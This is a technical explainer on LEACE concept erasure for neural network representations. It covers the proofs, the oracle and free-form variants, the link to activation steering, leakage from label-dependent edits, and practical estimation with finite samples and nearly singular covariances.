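The paper also describes a case in which the eraser that changes the embedding least is the zero map. The concept Z is itself a second embedding, and if Σ_XZ is square and invertible, the only matrix with PΣ_XZ = 0 is P = 0. This holds even if the covariances are small, because the condition depends on the directions in which X and Z covary, not on how strongly they do. Before erasing a concept with many numerical coordinates, it helps to check how many independent columns Σ_XZ has, because erasure removes one dimension for each.

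### One answer for every inner-product norm

Some errors may matter more than others, for example because a later layer is sensitive to certain directions. We can account for this with an inner-product norm, which replaces the squared length of an error v with vᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix for which vᵀMv is never negative. This is always a sum of squares of linear scores of v. With M = I, the scores are the coordinates of v.

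*LEACE* proves that the same P* is optimal for every M, because orthogonal projection is linear. P* replaces each coordinate of X with the nearest allowed sum, so for any weight vector a it also replaces the score a·X with the nearest allowed sum. P* therefore minimizes the error in every linear score at once, as well as any sum of squares of such errors. On the four points, counting errors in X₂ a hundred times as heavily raises the weighted squared error of LEACE to 100 and that of the orthogonal projection to 200, so LEACE remains the best choice.

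The right angle in the proof also gives the exact price of choosing another eraser. If r′ is any other affine map that guards the concept, Pythagoras' theorem gives

E‖r′(X) − X‖² = E‖r(X) − X‖² + E‖r′(X) − r(X)‖².

The mean squared change made by r′ exceeds LEACE's by the mean squared distance between their outputs. On the four points, setting X₂ to zero sends A to (1, 0), and LEACE sends it to (1, 1). The two outputs are 1 apart for every point, which accounts for the difference between the mean squared changes of 2 and 1.

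The smallest edit is therefore unique, since any eraser whose edit is equally small must have the same output with probability one. The matrix P* is also unique if Σ_XX is invertible. If the data don't vary in some direction, P can act on that direction in any way, because b can compensate. The formula leaves that direction unchanged. Uniqueness can also fail if M gives some direction zero weight, because changes along it then don't count toward the size of the edit.

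The theorem doesn't hold for every measure of distance. LEACE moves each of the four points by 1, while the orthogonal projection moves two points by 2 and leaves the other two in place, so the average distance is 1 for both. The average squared distance is 1 for LEACE and 2 for the orthogonal projection, because squaring gives large moves more weight.

### The shift that keeps the mean

The constraint PΣ_XZ = 0 doesn't involve b, so we can choose b purely to reduce the cost. Splitting X into its mean and its deviation from the mean gives

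E‖PX + b − X‖² = E‖(P − I)(X − μ)‖² + ‖Pμ + b − μ‖².

The cross terms vanish because deviations average to zero. The second term is zero when b = μ − Pμ, which keeps the mean of the output at μ. Since this b is best for every P, the proof could safely assume that X has mean zero.

Leaving out the shift can make the edit much larger. Suppose we add 10 to X₂ at each of the four points, which moves the mean to (0, 10). The covariances, and hence P*, stay the same. Without the shift, the eraser still sends (a, b) to (a, a), so the points end up near the origin. This adds 10² = 100 to the mean squared change, a hundred times what the erasure itself requires. The concept would still be gone, but every later layer would receive inputs far from those it was trained on.

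### Two classes

For a two-class concept, let δ be the mean of one class minus the mean of the other, and let p be the proportion of inputs in the first class. Each column of Σ_XZ is p(1 − p)δ or its negative, and the constant cancels from the formula, which becomes

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ_XX⁺(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ_XX⁺δ].

The fraction is a score for how far x lies towards one class, and LEACE subtracts that multiple of δ from x. Applying the eraser requires storing only μ, δ and the weight vector q = Σ_XX⁺δ / (δᵀΣ_XX⁺δ), and each edit takes one dot product and one subtraction. In matrix form, P* = I − δqᵀ.

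Up to scale, q is the weight vector of the least-squares probe for the class, and it determines how much to subtract. The difference between the class means, δ, determines the direction of the subtraction. On the four points, q is proportional to (−1, 1) and δ to (0, 1). EleutherAI's *diff in means* explains why an eraser has to remove δ and not q. For the usual convex classification losses, a linear predictor can beat the best constant only if its weights have a positive inner product with δ, and any such weights can do so after suitable rescaling and shifting. The weights of useful predictors can therefore point in many directions, but all of these predictors depend on δ.

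Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* that the kernel of P* contains only multiples of δ, even when the covariance matrix is singular. If P*x = 0, then x = δ(qᵀx), which is a multiple of δ.

The score is a rescaled version of the one in linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two classes. That method uses the within-class covariance S, which measures variation around each class's own mean, where LEACE uses Σ_XX. The two are related by Σ_XX = S + p(1 − p)δδᵀ. If S is invertible, we can set D = δᵀS⁻¹δ, the squared distance between the class means in units of within-class spread, and multiply out:

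Σ_XX S⁻¹δ = (1 + p(1 − p)D) δ.

So Σ_XX⁻¹δ and S⁻¹δ point the same way, and since their lengths cancel from the fraction, either covariance gives the same eraser.

Σ_XX is the safer choice because this substitution can make the edit much larger than necessary when S is singular. In the four-point data, both classes vary only along the diagonal, so both rows of S are (1, 1) and S has no inverse. Using its pseudoinverse in the formula produces the map from (a, b) to (a, −a). This map still erases the class, but it moves A from (1, 2) to (1, −1), and the mean squared change across the four points is 5, compared with 1 for the correct formula.

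### What the edit costs

LEACE moves each two-class point along δ by the score's fraction, so the cost is ‖δ‖² times the mean square of that fraction. The numerator δᵀΣ_XX⁺(X − μ) has variance δᵀΣ_XX⁺δ, and dividing by the denominator squared leaves 1/(δᵀΣ_XX⁺δ). The edit cost is therefore

‖δ‖² / (δᵀΣ_XX⁺δ).

For the four points, δ = (0, 2) and both quantities are 4, which gives 1 again. With more classes, the mean squared size of the edit is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of Σ_XZ (Σ_ZX Σ_XX⁺ Σ_XZ)⁺ Σ_ZX.

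When S is invertible, the two-class cost splits into two parts:

‖δ‖²/D + p(1 − p)‖δ‖².

The first part of the edit size comes from variation within the classes. LEACE does not take the label as input, so it can only estimate it from x, and differences between members of the same class affect the estimate. The second part comes from moving both class means to the overall mean, which any affine eraser must do. In the four-point data, the probe predicts the class without error, so the first part is zero and the whole edit size of 1 comes from moving the means.

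The first part doesn't depend on how far apart the classes are. If δ shrinks to half its length, its squared length and D both fall to a quarter, so their ratio stays the same. Erasing a faint concept therefore takes an edit about as large as the within-class part of the edit for a strong concept in the same direction. Only a concept whose class means already coincide needs no edit.

Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-Gated Provenance Attenuation for Frozen EEG Representations*, use the same geometry to remove traces of the recording equipment from representations of brain activity. In a Gaussian model, with distance measured in units of within-class spread, they find that the smallest affine correction has size 1 + Dp(1 − p), which is the same two-part sum in their units. Replacing a whole block of r coordinates with its mean would increase the size to r + Dp(1 − p), because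 the extra r − 1 directions would each add one unit without removing any more information about the equipment.

They also compared moving the score to its mean, as LEACE does, with moving it to the neutral point, where the model assigns both classes equal probability. When one class makes up 80% of the data and D = 4, the size of the edit by their formula is 1.64 for the mean and about 3.31 for the neutral point. The two points coincide only if the classes are equally common. Both edits remove the same information, because their results differ only by a constant.

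### Why the smallest edit is oblique

Erasure only requires P to send a certain set of directions to zero, so we can choose its range freely. If erasure fixed the range, the orthogonal projections used by earlier erasers would make the smallest edit.

With two classes, we can see how LEACE uses this freedom by rotating the coordinates so that one axis points along δ. We call the coordinate on that axis T and the others V. The class means differ only in T, so V is already uncorrelated with the concept and can stay as it is. The new value of T can depend only on V, because P sends δ to zero. LEACE replaces T with the best linear prediction of T from V, whereas an orthogonal projection about the mean replaces it with its average.

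The orthogonal edit therefore costs the full variance of T, and LEACE costs only the part of that variance that V can't explain. If R² is the share it can explain,

cost of LEACE = (1 − R²) × cost of the orthogonal projection.

On the four points, T is X₂, which has variance 2. The best prediction of X₂ from X₁ is X₁, which explains half of that variance, so the mean squared change LEACE makes is 1. If V explained 90% of the variance of T, LEACE's mean squared change would be a tenth of the orthogonal projection's. If V explained none of it, the two edits would be identical. This happens exactly when δ lies along a principal axis of the data (an eigenvector of Σ_XX).

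The smaller edit matters mainly for layers that stay frozen. On the four points, the two erasers output (a, a) and (a, 0), which contain the same information, so a classifier trained from scratch on either could do equally well. A frozen layer learned its weights on the original points and will usually behave more predictably on inputs close to them. The size of the edit predicts that behaviour only roughly, because a small change in a direction the layer is sensitive to can matter more than a large change in another direction. An oblique projection can also lengthen vectors, as when it moves B from (1, 0) to (1, 1), which is a concern when erasers are applied at many layers in turn.

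It remains to check that P* is a projection at all. Write R for W⁺QW, so that P* = I − R. Then

R² = W⁺Q(WW⁺)QW.

WW⁺ is the orthogonal projection onto the range of W. Every column of WΣ_XZ lies in that range, and Q maps onto the space spanned by those columns, so WW⁺Q = Q. That leaves W⁺QQW, and since QQ = Q, we get R² = R. Therefore

(P*)² = (I − R)² = I − 2R + R² = I − R = P*.

A projection matrix is orthogonal only if it is symmetric, and P* generally isn't. For the four points, the rows of P* are (1, 0) and (1, 0), while the rows of its transpose are (1, 1) and (0, 0). The projection I − Q is orthogonal in the whitened space, but unwhitening generally makes it oblique.

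LEACE's advantage over orthogonal projection depends on the data having the covariance used in the formula. In *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough*, Aimoldin and colleagues measure the mean squared change an eraser makes to reference data with variance one in every direction, regardless of the data used to fit the eraser. This change is exactly 1 for an orthogonal projection that removes one direction. For LEACE's matrix it is ‖δ‖²‖q‖², which is never below 1 and equals 2 for the four-point eraser. LEACE's edit is larger in that example because it relies on predicting X₂ from X₁, which doesn't help when the two are uncorrelated. The same can happen when an eraser is applied to a new kind of input.

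### White data and activation steering

Data with variance one in every direction and no correlations are called white. If X is white, Σ_XX and W are both the identity matrix, and the formula reduces to r(x) = x − Q(x − μ), where Q is now the orthogonal projection onto the columns of Σ_XZ. For two classes this is

r(x) = x − δ · δᵀ(x − μ)/‖δ‖²,

which is mean projection applied about the mean. Here V can't help to predict T, so LEACE has nothing to gain from slanting the projection. The same holds if all variances are equal but not one.

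*MidSteer* uses this special case to connect LEACE with activation steering. A common way to suppress a concept is to compute a steering vector s, the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it, and replace each activation h with h − ⟨h, s⟩s, where ⟨h, s⟩ is the dot product. *MidSteer* proves that this is the smallest affine edit that erases the concept if the activations have mean zero and identity covariance.

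The result also requires s to have length one, which the corollary doesn't state but the appendix on implementation assumes. The edit multiplies the difference between the class means, δ, by 1 − ‖s‖². With ‖s‖ = 0.5, three quarters of the difference remains. With ‖s‖ = 1.8, which is possible for white data with balanced classes, the difference reverses and more than doubles. After s is rescaled to length one, the edit erases the concept on any data because it sends δ to zero, but its cost is no longer minimal when the data aren't white. On the four points, it is the orthogonal projection that costs 2.

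The same formula describes partial erasure and reversal. If we multiply the subtracted term by a strength β, the covariance between the edited representation and the concept becomes (1 − β)Σ_XZ. Setting β = 1 erases the concept, values between 0 and 1 weaken it, and β = 2 flips the sign of the covariance without changing its size. *MidSteer* calls the β = 2 edit LEACE-Switch and proves that it is the smallest affine edit that flips the sign this way. On white data with a steering vector s of length one, the edit becomes the reflection h − 2⟨h, s⟩s, which practitioners already used to swap a concept for its opposite.

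Experiments with switching give some idea of how much the covariance helps on real activations. *MidSteer* used the plain reflection and LEACE-Switch to turn horses into motorcycles in SDXL, an image generator, and both made the switch about equally well. To measure side effects, it compared the edited and original models' pictures of other subjects using FID, a distance between sets of images for which lower is better. LEACE-Switch scored 25.2 against the plain reflection's 42.7 on cows, 12.6 against 18.9 on pigs and 20.8 against 28.6 on dogs, but it did slightly worse on legislators, with 28.2 against 24.6.

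An experiment on the language model Llama-2-7B-chat tested turning toxic text into helpful text, with another model rating how well unrelated concepts survived. At strength 3, plain steering scored 8.45 and LEACE-Switch scored 8.47. At strength 5, plain steering fell to 3.11, while LEACE-Switch stayed at 8.47. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the covariance, because plain steering skips the centring step as well as the whitening. The gap may also be smaller for ordinary erasure at β = 1 than for switching at high strength, since any unnecessary movement grows in proportion to β.

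## Erasers that use the true label or a nonlinear function

LEACE makes the smallest edit of any affine eraser whose only input is the representation x. An eraser can make a smaller edit if it also uses each point's true label or applies a nonlinear function to x. EleutherAI derived the smallest edit for both cases, and each formula is the LEACE formula with one part replaced.

### Oracle LEACE

In computer science, an oracle is a source that supplies the right answer on request. Oracle LEACE, which *LEACE* derives in an appendix and EleutherAI discusses further in a blog post, takes both x and its true label z. It returns the closest X′ to X, in mean squared distance, among all random vectors that have zero covariance with Z. The solution is the residual from regressing X on Z, plus a constant that keeps the mean in place:

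X′ = X − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z]).

A probe predicts the label from the representation, whereas this regression predicts the representation from the label. With one-hot labels, the best prediction of X for a class is the class mean. Oracle LEACE therefore subtracts the mean of the point's class and adds the overall mean, which moves each class as a rigid block. For two classes coded 1 and 0, with a proportion p in class 1 and a difference in means δ, this becomes

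X′ = X + (p − Z)δ.

If the classes are equally common, each moves by half of δ towards the other. If class 1 makes up 10% of the data, its points move by 0.9δ and the other points move by 0.1δ.

The edit cost is p(1 − p)‖δ‖², which is LEACE's two-class cost without the part that comes from estimating the label.

### Free-form LEACE

Free-form LEACE, from another post by EleutherAI, uses no labels once it is fitted, but r(x) can be any function of x. It requires the conditional expectation f(x) = E[Z | X = x]. For one-hot labels, f(x) is the list of class probabilities at x. The smallest edit is

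r(x) = x − Σ_XZ Σ_ff⁺ (f(x) − E[Z]),

where Σ_ff is the covariance matrix of f(X). The proof depends on the fact that Cov(r(X), Z) = Cov(r(X), f(X)). Among all inputs with the same x, r(x) is constant, so the average of r(x)Z is r(x)f(x). A function of x is therefore uncorrelated with the label exactly when it is uncorrelated with f(X), which the eraser can compute.

EleutherAI proved a more general form of the theorem, in which the eraser can use one object to edit another. For example, it could estimate the label from a whole sentence and then edit the activations at one layer.

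### One formula for all three

Oracle LEACE, free-form LEACE and ordinary LEACE are all instances of

x − Σ_XZ Σ_gg⁺ (g − E[g]).

In oracle LEACE, g is the true label Z. In free-form LEACE, it is the conditional expectation of Z, and in ordinary LEACE, it is the ordinary least-squares prediction of Z from x.

The derivation uses the set of outputs each eraser may produce in a single coordinate, called its allowed scores. Oracle LEACE allows any random variable with finite variance, free-form LEACE allows any function of x with finite variance, and ordinary LEACE allows any weighted sum of the coordinates of x plus a constant. In all three cases, every coordinate of X is an allowed score, and adding or rescaling allowed scores gives another allowed score. Let g be the prediction of Z with the lowest mean squared error among those whose coordinates are allowed scores.

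1. The prediction error Z − g is uncorrelated with every allowed score. Otherwise, adding a small multiple of that score to g would improve the prediction. An allowed score is therefore uncorrelated with Z exactly when it is uncorrelated with g.
2. Among the scores uncorrelated with g, the closest to the coordinate Xᵢ is the residual from regressing Xᵢ on g, with the mean added back. This is an allowed score, because it combines Xᵢ with coordinates of g. For all coordinates together, it is X − Σ_Xg Σ_gg⁺ (g − E[g]).
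3. Each Xᵢ is itself an allowed score, so step 1 gives Cov(Xᵢ, Z) = Cov(Xᵢ, g). Hence Σ_Xg = Σ_XZ, which gives the common formula.

The term g is the best prediction of Z from the allowed quantities. If every quantity is allowed, g = Z, which is a perfect prediction. If g must be a function of x, it is the conditional expectation E[Z | x]. If g must be an affine function of x, it is E[Z] + Σ_ZX Σ_XX⁺ (x − μ). The covariance matrix of this affine g is Σ_ZX Σ_XX⁺ Σ_XZ, and substituting both into the common formula gives the two-regression form of LEACE.

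When the label is a single number, the mean squared edit for all three erasers is ‖Σ_XZ‖²/Var(g), where g is the eraser's prediction of the label, or the label Z itself for oracle LEACE. A better prediction has a larger variance, so the edit is smaller. The mean squared edit of oracle LEACE divided by that of ordinary LEACE is Var(g)/Var(Z), with g the linear prediction, which is the R² of the least-squares probe. If the probe explains 90% of the variance, using the true labels reduces the mean squared edit by only 10%.

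In the four-point example, all three erasers are the same. With the classes coded as +1 and −1, the label equals X₂ − X₁, so a linear prediction is perfect and g = Z for all three. Free-form LEACE also reduces to ordinary LEACE whenever the conditional expectation is affine in x, as it is when a numerical concept is jointly Gaussian with the representation.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose X = Z + N, where Z is +1 or −1 with equal probability and N is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The covariance of X and Z is 1, so the mean squared change to X is 1/Var(g).

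| Eraser | g | Edited value | Edit cost | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | z | x − z | 1 | 1 |
| Free-form | tanh(x) | x − 1.82 tanh(x) | 1.82 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary LEACE | x/2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Ordinary LEACE replaces every point with 0, because the only linear direction available carries the label and an affine eraser has to remove it entirely. Oracle LEACE subtracts the label and returns the noise. The noise is independent of the label here, so even a nonlinear classifier can't predict the label from it better than chance.

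Free-form LEACE uses the conditional expectation of the label given x, which is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1. When the noise is Gaussian, this is the S-shaped function tanh(x). Its variance is about 0.55, compared with 0.5 for the linear prediction, so the mean squared edit is only 9% smaller than LEACE's. The output has the same mean in both classes but keeps some nonlinear information about the label. An output above 0.41 can only come from an x above about 2.2, where the label is +1 roughly 99% of the time.

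### When the conditional expectation is an estimate

EleutherAI describes estimating E[Z | X = x] as the main difficulty with free-form LEACE, especially in high dimensions. It suggests training a neural network on a large dataset to estimate it, but its code applies the method only to a toy problem where the expectation has an exact formula.

A poor estimate increases the edit cost and can also prevent full erasure. The formula erases the concept only if the covariance of g with Z equals the covariance of g with itself. The true conditional expectation always satisfies this, but a classifier's estimate may not. In the one-dimensional example, an overconfident classifier might output the sign of x instead of tanh(x). The formula would then give x − sign(x), which leaves 32% of the original covariance with the label.

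We can repair this by treating the classifier's output as extra coordinates, fitting an ordinary least-squares prediction of Z from x and those coordinates, and using that prediction as g. The allowed scores are then weighted sums of all these quantities, so the three steps of the derivation still apply. On the data used for the fit, the class means match exactly and the mean squared change to x is at most that of LEACE. In the example, using the sign of x as the extra coordinate gives a mean squared change of 1.88, between 1.82 and 2.

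### How a label-dependent edit can add information

EleutherAI warns against training deep neural networks on the output of oracle LEACE. Because the edit depends on the label, it can add nonlinear information about the concept while removing all the linear information.

For example, suppose a single feature X is 1 for 60% of the plus class and 40% of the minus class, and 0 otherwise, and that the classes are equally common. The best guess of the class from X is then right 60% of the time. Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.1 from X for every member of the plus class and adds 0.1 for every member of the minus class. Both means are now 0.5, so the concept is linearly guarded. But the plus class has only the values −0.1 and 0.9, and the minus class only 0.1 and 1.1, so a lookup table identifies the class every time. The mutual information between the feature and the class has risen from 0.03 bits to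 1 bit. Ordinary and free-form LEACE would both replace every value with 0.5.

The same thing happens on real data. Biomedical researchers often use confound regression, which regresses each feature on a nuisance variable such as age and keeps the residuals. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) studied the extreme case where the nuisance variable is the prediction target itself. Apart from a constant shift, this edit is oracle LEACE. On data about bank customers, it raised a small decision tree's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.98, although the edited features had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals. When the researchers first shuffled the features to destroy any relation to the target, the tree scored 0.48 before the edit and 0.99 after it, so the information must have come from the edit.

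Across ten benchmark datasets, the edit improved decision trees on eight and small neural networks on seven, while linear models did worse, as linear guardedness implies. Hamdan and colleagues traced the leak to features with few distinct values or skewed distributions. When they generated 100 normally distributed features unrelated to the target, the edit leaked nothing that a random forest could use. This agrees with the one-dimensional Gaussian example, where shifting the classes made them identical.

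This can matter even when the nuisance variable isn't the target. In a dataset of 126 people, a random forest predicted attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from speech with an AUROC of 0.71. After the researchers regressed out a depression score whose correlation with the diagnosis was 0.61, the AUROC rose to 0.91, and it was still 0.84 with shuffled features. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* also attributes better predictions after confound regression to leakage, but the differences there were small.

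In a preliminary observation, EleutherAI found that deep networks trained from scratch on data edited by oracle LEACE often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI calls this backfiring but has not published figures for it. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, later found the same effect with a label-dependent eraser that also equalises the classes' covariances.

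An eraser that sees only x cannot add information in this way. Applying any classifier c to r(x) gives a classifier of x, c(r(x)), so the best possible accuracy from r(x) can't exceed the best possible accuracy from x. The data processing inequality gives the corresponding bound on mutual information, I(r(X); Z) ≤ I(X; Z). This inequality doesn't apply to oracle LEACE, whose output depends on z as well as x.

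EleutherAI concludes that ordinary LEACE should be safe in any context. The data processing inequality alone doesn't establish this, because processing can still make information easier to use, as decryption does. But ordinary LEACE is affine, so a network that begins with an unrestricted linear layer can absorb the eraser's matrix and shift into that layer, and could have computed the same output from the original x. This argument doesn't apply to free-form LEACE, whose function f may be a trained classifier for the concept being erased. If that classifier has memorised its training labels, f(x) is close to z on those points, and the edit there is nearly the same as the oracle eraser's. Fitting the classifier on separate data avoids this.

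The inequality also has to be applied carefully when the eraser uses something other than the representation it edits. An eraser that estimates the label from a whole sentence can add information that the representation lacked, though no more than the sentence contains.

### Which eraser to use

Ordinary LEACE is the right default if someone will train a nonlinear network, including a nonlinear probe, on the edited representations. A nonlinear probe trained on the output of oracle LEACE may recover the concept from traces of the edit that the original model never used.

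Oracle LEACE can be used on a frozen model if the true labels are available whenever the model runs. EleutherAI expects it to be most useful for frozen models, because they can't adapt to the traces left by the edit. Researchers studying a model on a labelled dataset often have the labels they need. A hiring system usually would not, since the eraser would need each applicant's gender to remove it. Researchers can use the R² of a linear probe to determine how much smaller the edit would be than with ordinary LEACE. If R² is close to 1, the difference is small.

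Oracle LEACE also needs accurate labels. Suppose two classes are equally common and 10% of the labels in each are wrong at random. The measured difference between the class means shrinks from δ to 0.8δ, and oracle LEACE moves the mislabelled points the wrong way, so 36% of the true difference remains. Ordinary LEACE is unaffected if the sample is large, because it depends only on the direction of the measured difference, which is still that of δ. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* describes a similar problem with numerical concepts, where regressing on a noisy measurement of a feature can leave part of the feature in the residual. If the measurement has a correlation of 0.7 with the feature, as in one of its examples, the residual still explains 51% of the feature's variance.

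When labels aren't available at run time, a practitioner can use either ordinary or free-form LEACE. For a two-class concept, the mean squared change made by the free-form edit divided by that made by the ordinary edit equals the linear probe's R² divided by the R² of the best nonlinear predictor. Both R² values can be estimated on held-out data. If a nonlinear probe explains little more of the label's variance than a linear one, estimating the conditional expectation isn't worthwhile.

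## Estimating the eraser from data

The formulas for LEACE and its variants use the true means and covariances of the representations, which in practice we estimate from labelled examples. Ordinary LEACE needs only the mean μ, the covariance Σ_XX and the cross-covariance Σ_XZ. These take little time or memory to compute, but getting enough of the right data is harder.

### The procedure

1. Choose a layer and the token positions to edit. A classifier built on BERT often reads one vector per text, so the eraser needs only that vector. A language model uses the vectors at every position. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues placed the eraser at the input of each transformer block, just after the normalisation step. An eraser fitted there doesn't suit the activations before normalisation, which have a different mean and covariance.
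2. Give every vector a label. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from BERT, each piece of a word took the tag of the whole word.
3. Run the model on the labelled data. After each batch, update the statistics and discard the activations.
4. Compute the eraser and store it as two thin matrices and the mean.
5. At inference, subtract the eraser's correction from each vector at the chosen place.

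Erasing at several layers means repeating this in order from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes the activations that follow.

For step 3, let μ be the mean of the vectors seen so far and ν the mean of their labels. When a batch arrives, we first compute the new means, μ′ and ν′, over all the data including the batch. We then update two running sums:

S_XX ← S_XX + Σ (x − μ)(x − μ′)ᵀ

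S_XZ ← S_XZ + Σ (x − μ)(z − ν′)ᵀ

where Σ sums over the batch. Dividing both by the number of vectors at the end gives Σ_XX and Σ_XZ. On the four points, a first batch of A and B has mean (1, 1), and S_XX has rows (0, 0) and (0, 2). The second batch, C and D, moves the mean to (0, 0) and adds rows (4, 4) and (4, 6). Dividing the total by 4 gives rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), as before.

Averaging the raw products xxᵀ and subtracting μμᵀ at the end is simpler, but it can lose precision. If a coordinate has mean 1,000 and variance 1, its squares are about a million. A 32-bit float has only about seven significant digits, so the variance shows up only in the last digit.

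For step 4, we compute W from the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of Σ_XX, and take the singular value decomposition of WΣ_XZ. Let U hold the left singular vectors whose singular values aren't zero. Then Q = UUᵀ, and the eraser is

r(x) = x − A·B(x − μ), with A = W⁺U and B = UᵀW.

On the four points, A and B are the column (0, 1) and the row (−1, 1) from the two-regression form.

### What it costs

For a model with vectors of 4,096 entries, Σ_XX has 16.8 million entries and takes 67 MB in 32-bit precision or 134 MB in 64-bit. With 18 part-of-speech tags, Σ_XZ adds 0.3 MB. Belrose and colleagues fitted their erasers for language models on 2²² tokens, about 4.2 million. Storing those tokens' activations at one layer would take 69 GB.

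Updating Σ_XX takes about 17 million multiplications per token. A language model with 7 billion weights does roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so the update adds about 0.25% to that count for each layer. Computing the eraser takes on the order of d³ operations and is done only once.

The eraser is much smaller than the statistics. For 18 tags, A has 17 columns and B has 17 rows, and together they occupy 0.6 MB. Multiplying by B and then A takes about 139,000 multiplications per token, compared with 17 million for the full matrix P*.

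### The authors' library

EleutherAI's *concept-erasure* (2023) is an open-source Python package with two main classes. `LeaceFitter` holds the running statistics, and its `update()` method adds a batch. The fitter computes the eraser only when the user accesses its `eraser` property. Because the fitter's memory grows with d², the package's page, *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, suggests discarding it afterwards. `LeaceEraser` holds the result, whose memory grows with d times the number of concept classes. If the data fit in memory, `LeaceEraser.fit` computes the eraser in one call.

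The documentation's streaming example creates a fitter with d coordinates and one label column, which is enough for two classes coded 0 and 1. Concepts with three or more classes need one-hot columns.

In the documentation's other example, the largest weight of a logistic regression on 2,048 points with 128 features is above 0.1 before erasure and below 0.0001 after it. The eraser and the regression are fit on the same points, so this confirms that the arithmetic works but not that the erasure holds on new data.

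The library also shrinks the covariance, which means mixing the sample covariance with a simpler matrix. Nora Belrose, posting on GitHub as norabelrose (2023), in *Use shrinkage for (cross-)covariance estimation*, explained that this makes the estimate robust to small samples. The simpler matrix is a multiple of the identity with the same trace. The mixing weight comes from Bodnar, Gupta and Parolya (2013), in *On the Strong Convergence of the Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator*, who made no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. They proved that, as dimension and sample size grow together, their estimator has the smallest squared error of any linear shrinkage estimator. In the code that Belrose posted, the weight on the identity simplifies to

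(d/n) · (mean of the eigenvalues)² / (variance of the eigenvalues),

so it fades as the sample grows. With 768 dimensions, 20,000 points and eigenvalues whose standard deviation is three times their mean, it is 0.4%.

### Nearly singular covariances

Whitening divides each direction by its standard deviation, so directions that barely vary get very large weights. Such directions are common. LayerNorm, the normalisation step in many language models, subtracts the average of a vector's entries before a learned rescaling. This leaves one direction with no variance, and rounding can turn its zero eigenvalue in the covariance matrix into a tiny positive or negative one. The covariance matrix is also singular when the sample has fewer points than dimensions.

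Suppose X₁ has variance 1 and X₂ has variance 0.000001, the two are uncorrelated, and the two classes are equally common. The class means differ by 1 in X₁ and by 0.001 in X₂. By the two-class formula, the eraser's weight vector q is (0.5, 500). The eraser works well on the fitting data, where X₂ varies by about 0.001. But if X₂ moves by 0.1 on a new input, the eraser shifts X₁ by 50.

Several safeguards prevent this. One is a ridge, which adds a small constant to every eigenvalue. *Need We Teach Foundation Models What is a Generative Image* (2026), a paper on detecting generated images, uses a ridge to keep whitening from amplifying background noise. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), a paper on finding defects in industrial products, describes shrinkage, setting a minimum eigenvalue, and adding a small amount to the diagonal when a matrix factorisation fails. The table applies some of these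 safeguards to the example.

| Safeguard | Class means equal on fitting data? | Mean squared edit | Edit if X₂ moves by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 0.5 | 50 |
| Shrinkage, 1% weight on the identity | yes | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Eigenvalue floor of 0.01 | yes | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Ignore directions with variance below 0.01 | no | 1.0 | 0 |
| Orthogonal projection, no whitening | yes | 1.0 | 0.0001 |

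Shrinkage and the floor make the edit larger but leave the erasure exact, because the condition PΣ_XZ = 0 doesn't involve Σ_XX. In the two-regression form of LEACE, we can replace Σ_XX with any positive definite matrix and P still sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero. If that matrix is the identity, P is the orthogonal projection, so shrinkage moves the eraser from LEACE towards mean projection. For the four points, the library's formula gives the identity a weight of 0.9. The eraser then sends (a, b) to about (a, 0.07a). This still erases the class, but the mean squared edit is 1.87 instead of 1.

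W and W⁺ must both come from the same regularised covariance matrix. If we whiten with the regularised covariance and unwhiten with the original one, PΣ_XZ is no longer zero. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* reports results for exact LEACE and a regularised adaptation separately, which is sensible because the two make different edits.

Ignoring low-variance directions weakens the erasure. In the example, it leaves the whole class difference in X₂. That difference is tiny and might not affect a frozen layer, but a probe that rescales its inputs could reach an AUROC of 0.79 if the classes are Gaussian.

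The library also has a tolerance for a second cut-off, which applies to the singular values of WΣ_XZ. Without this cut-off, the eraser would remove an extra, arbitrary direction, because the columns of Σ_XZ add up to zero and so one singular value is pure rounding error. But a high cut-off can miss a rare class. For a single 0/1 label column, the singular value is the standard deviation of the label times the square root of the linear probe's R². With a cut-off of 0.01, the eraser ignores a balanced concept only if R² is below 0.0004, but it ignores a class that makes up 0.1% of the data if R² is below about 0.1. Dividing the label column by its standard deviation fixes this and doesn't change the exact eraser, which depends only on the column's direction.

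### How much a finite sample leaves behind

After erasure, the class means are equal up to rounding on the data used for fitting, but not on new data, because the eraser removes the measured difference between the means rather than the true one.

Suppose the representation has 768 whitened dimensions and we fit the eraser on 10,000 points per class. In each dimension, the error in a class mean has variance 1/10,000, so the error in the difference between the two means has variance 2/10,000. Over all dimensions, the expected squared error is 768 × 2/10,000 ≈ 0.154. The eraser removes the true difference plus this error, so a gap of about √0.154 ≈ 0.39 standard deviations remains. If the classes are Gaussian, a linear classifier along the direction of this gap would reach an AUROC of Φ(0.39/√2) ≈ 0.61, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

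| Points per class | Gap, 768 dimensions | AUROC | Gap, 4,096 dimensions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.53 |

The gap doesn't depend on how strong the concept was, as long as the original difference was much larger than the sampling error. Shrinkage doesn't help because the error is in the class means.

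*Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives the general formula for the squared gap as (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)), where n is the total number of points and p is the share in one class. The number of points in the rarer class therefore matters most. With a million points, only 1,000 of them positive, the gap in 768 dimensions is 0.88 and the AUROC is 0.73, which is worse than with 10,000 points in each class.

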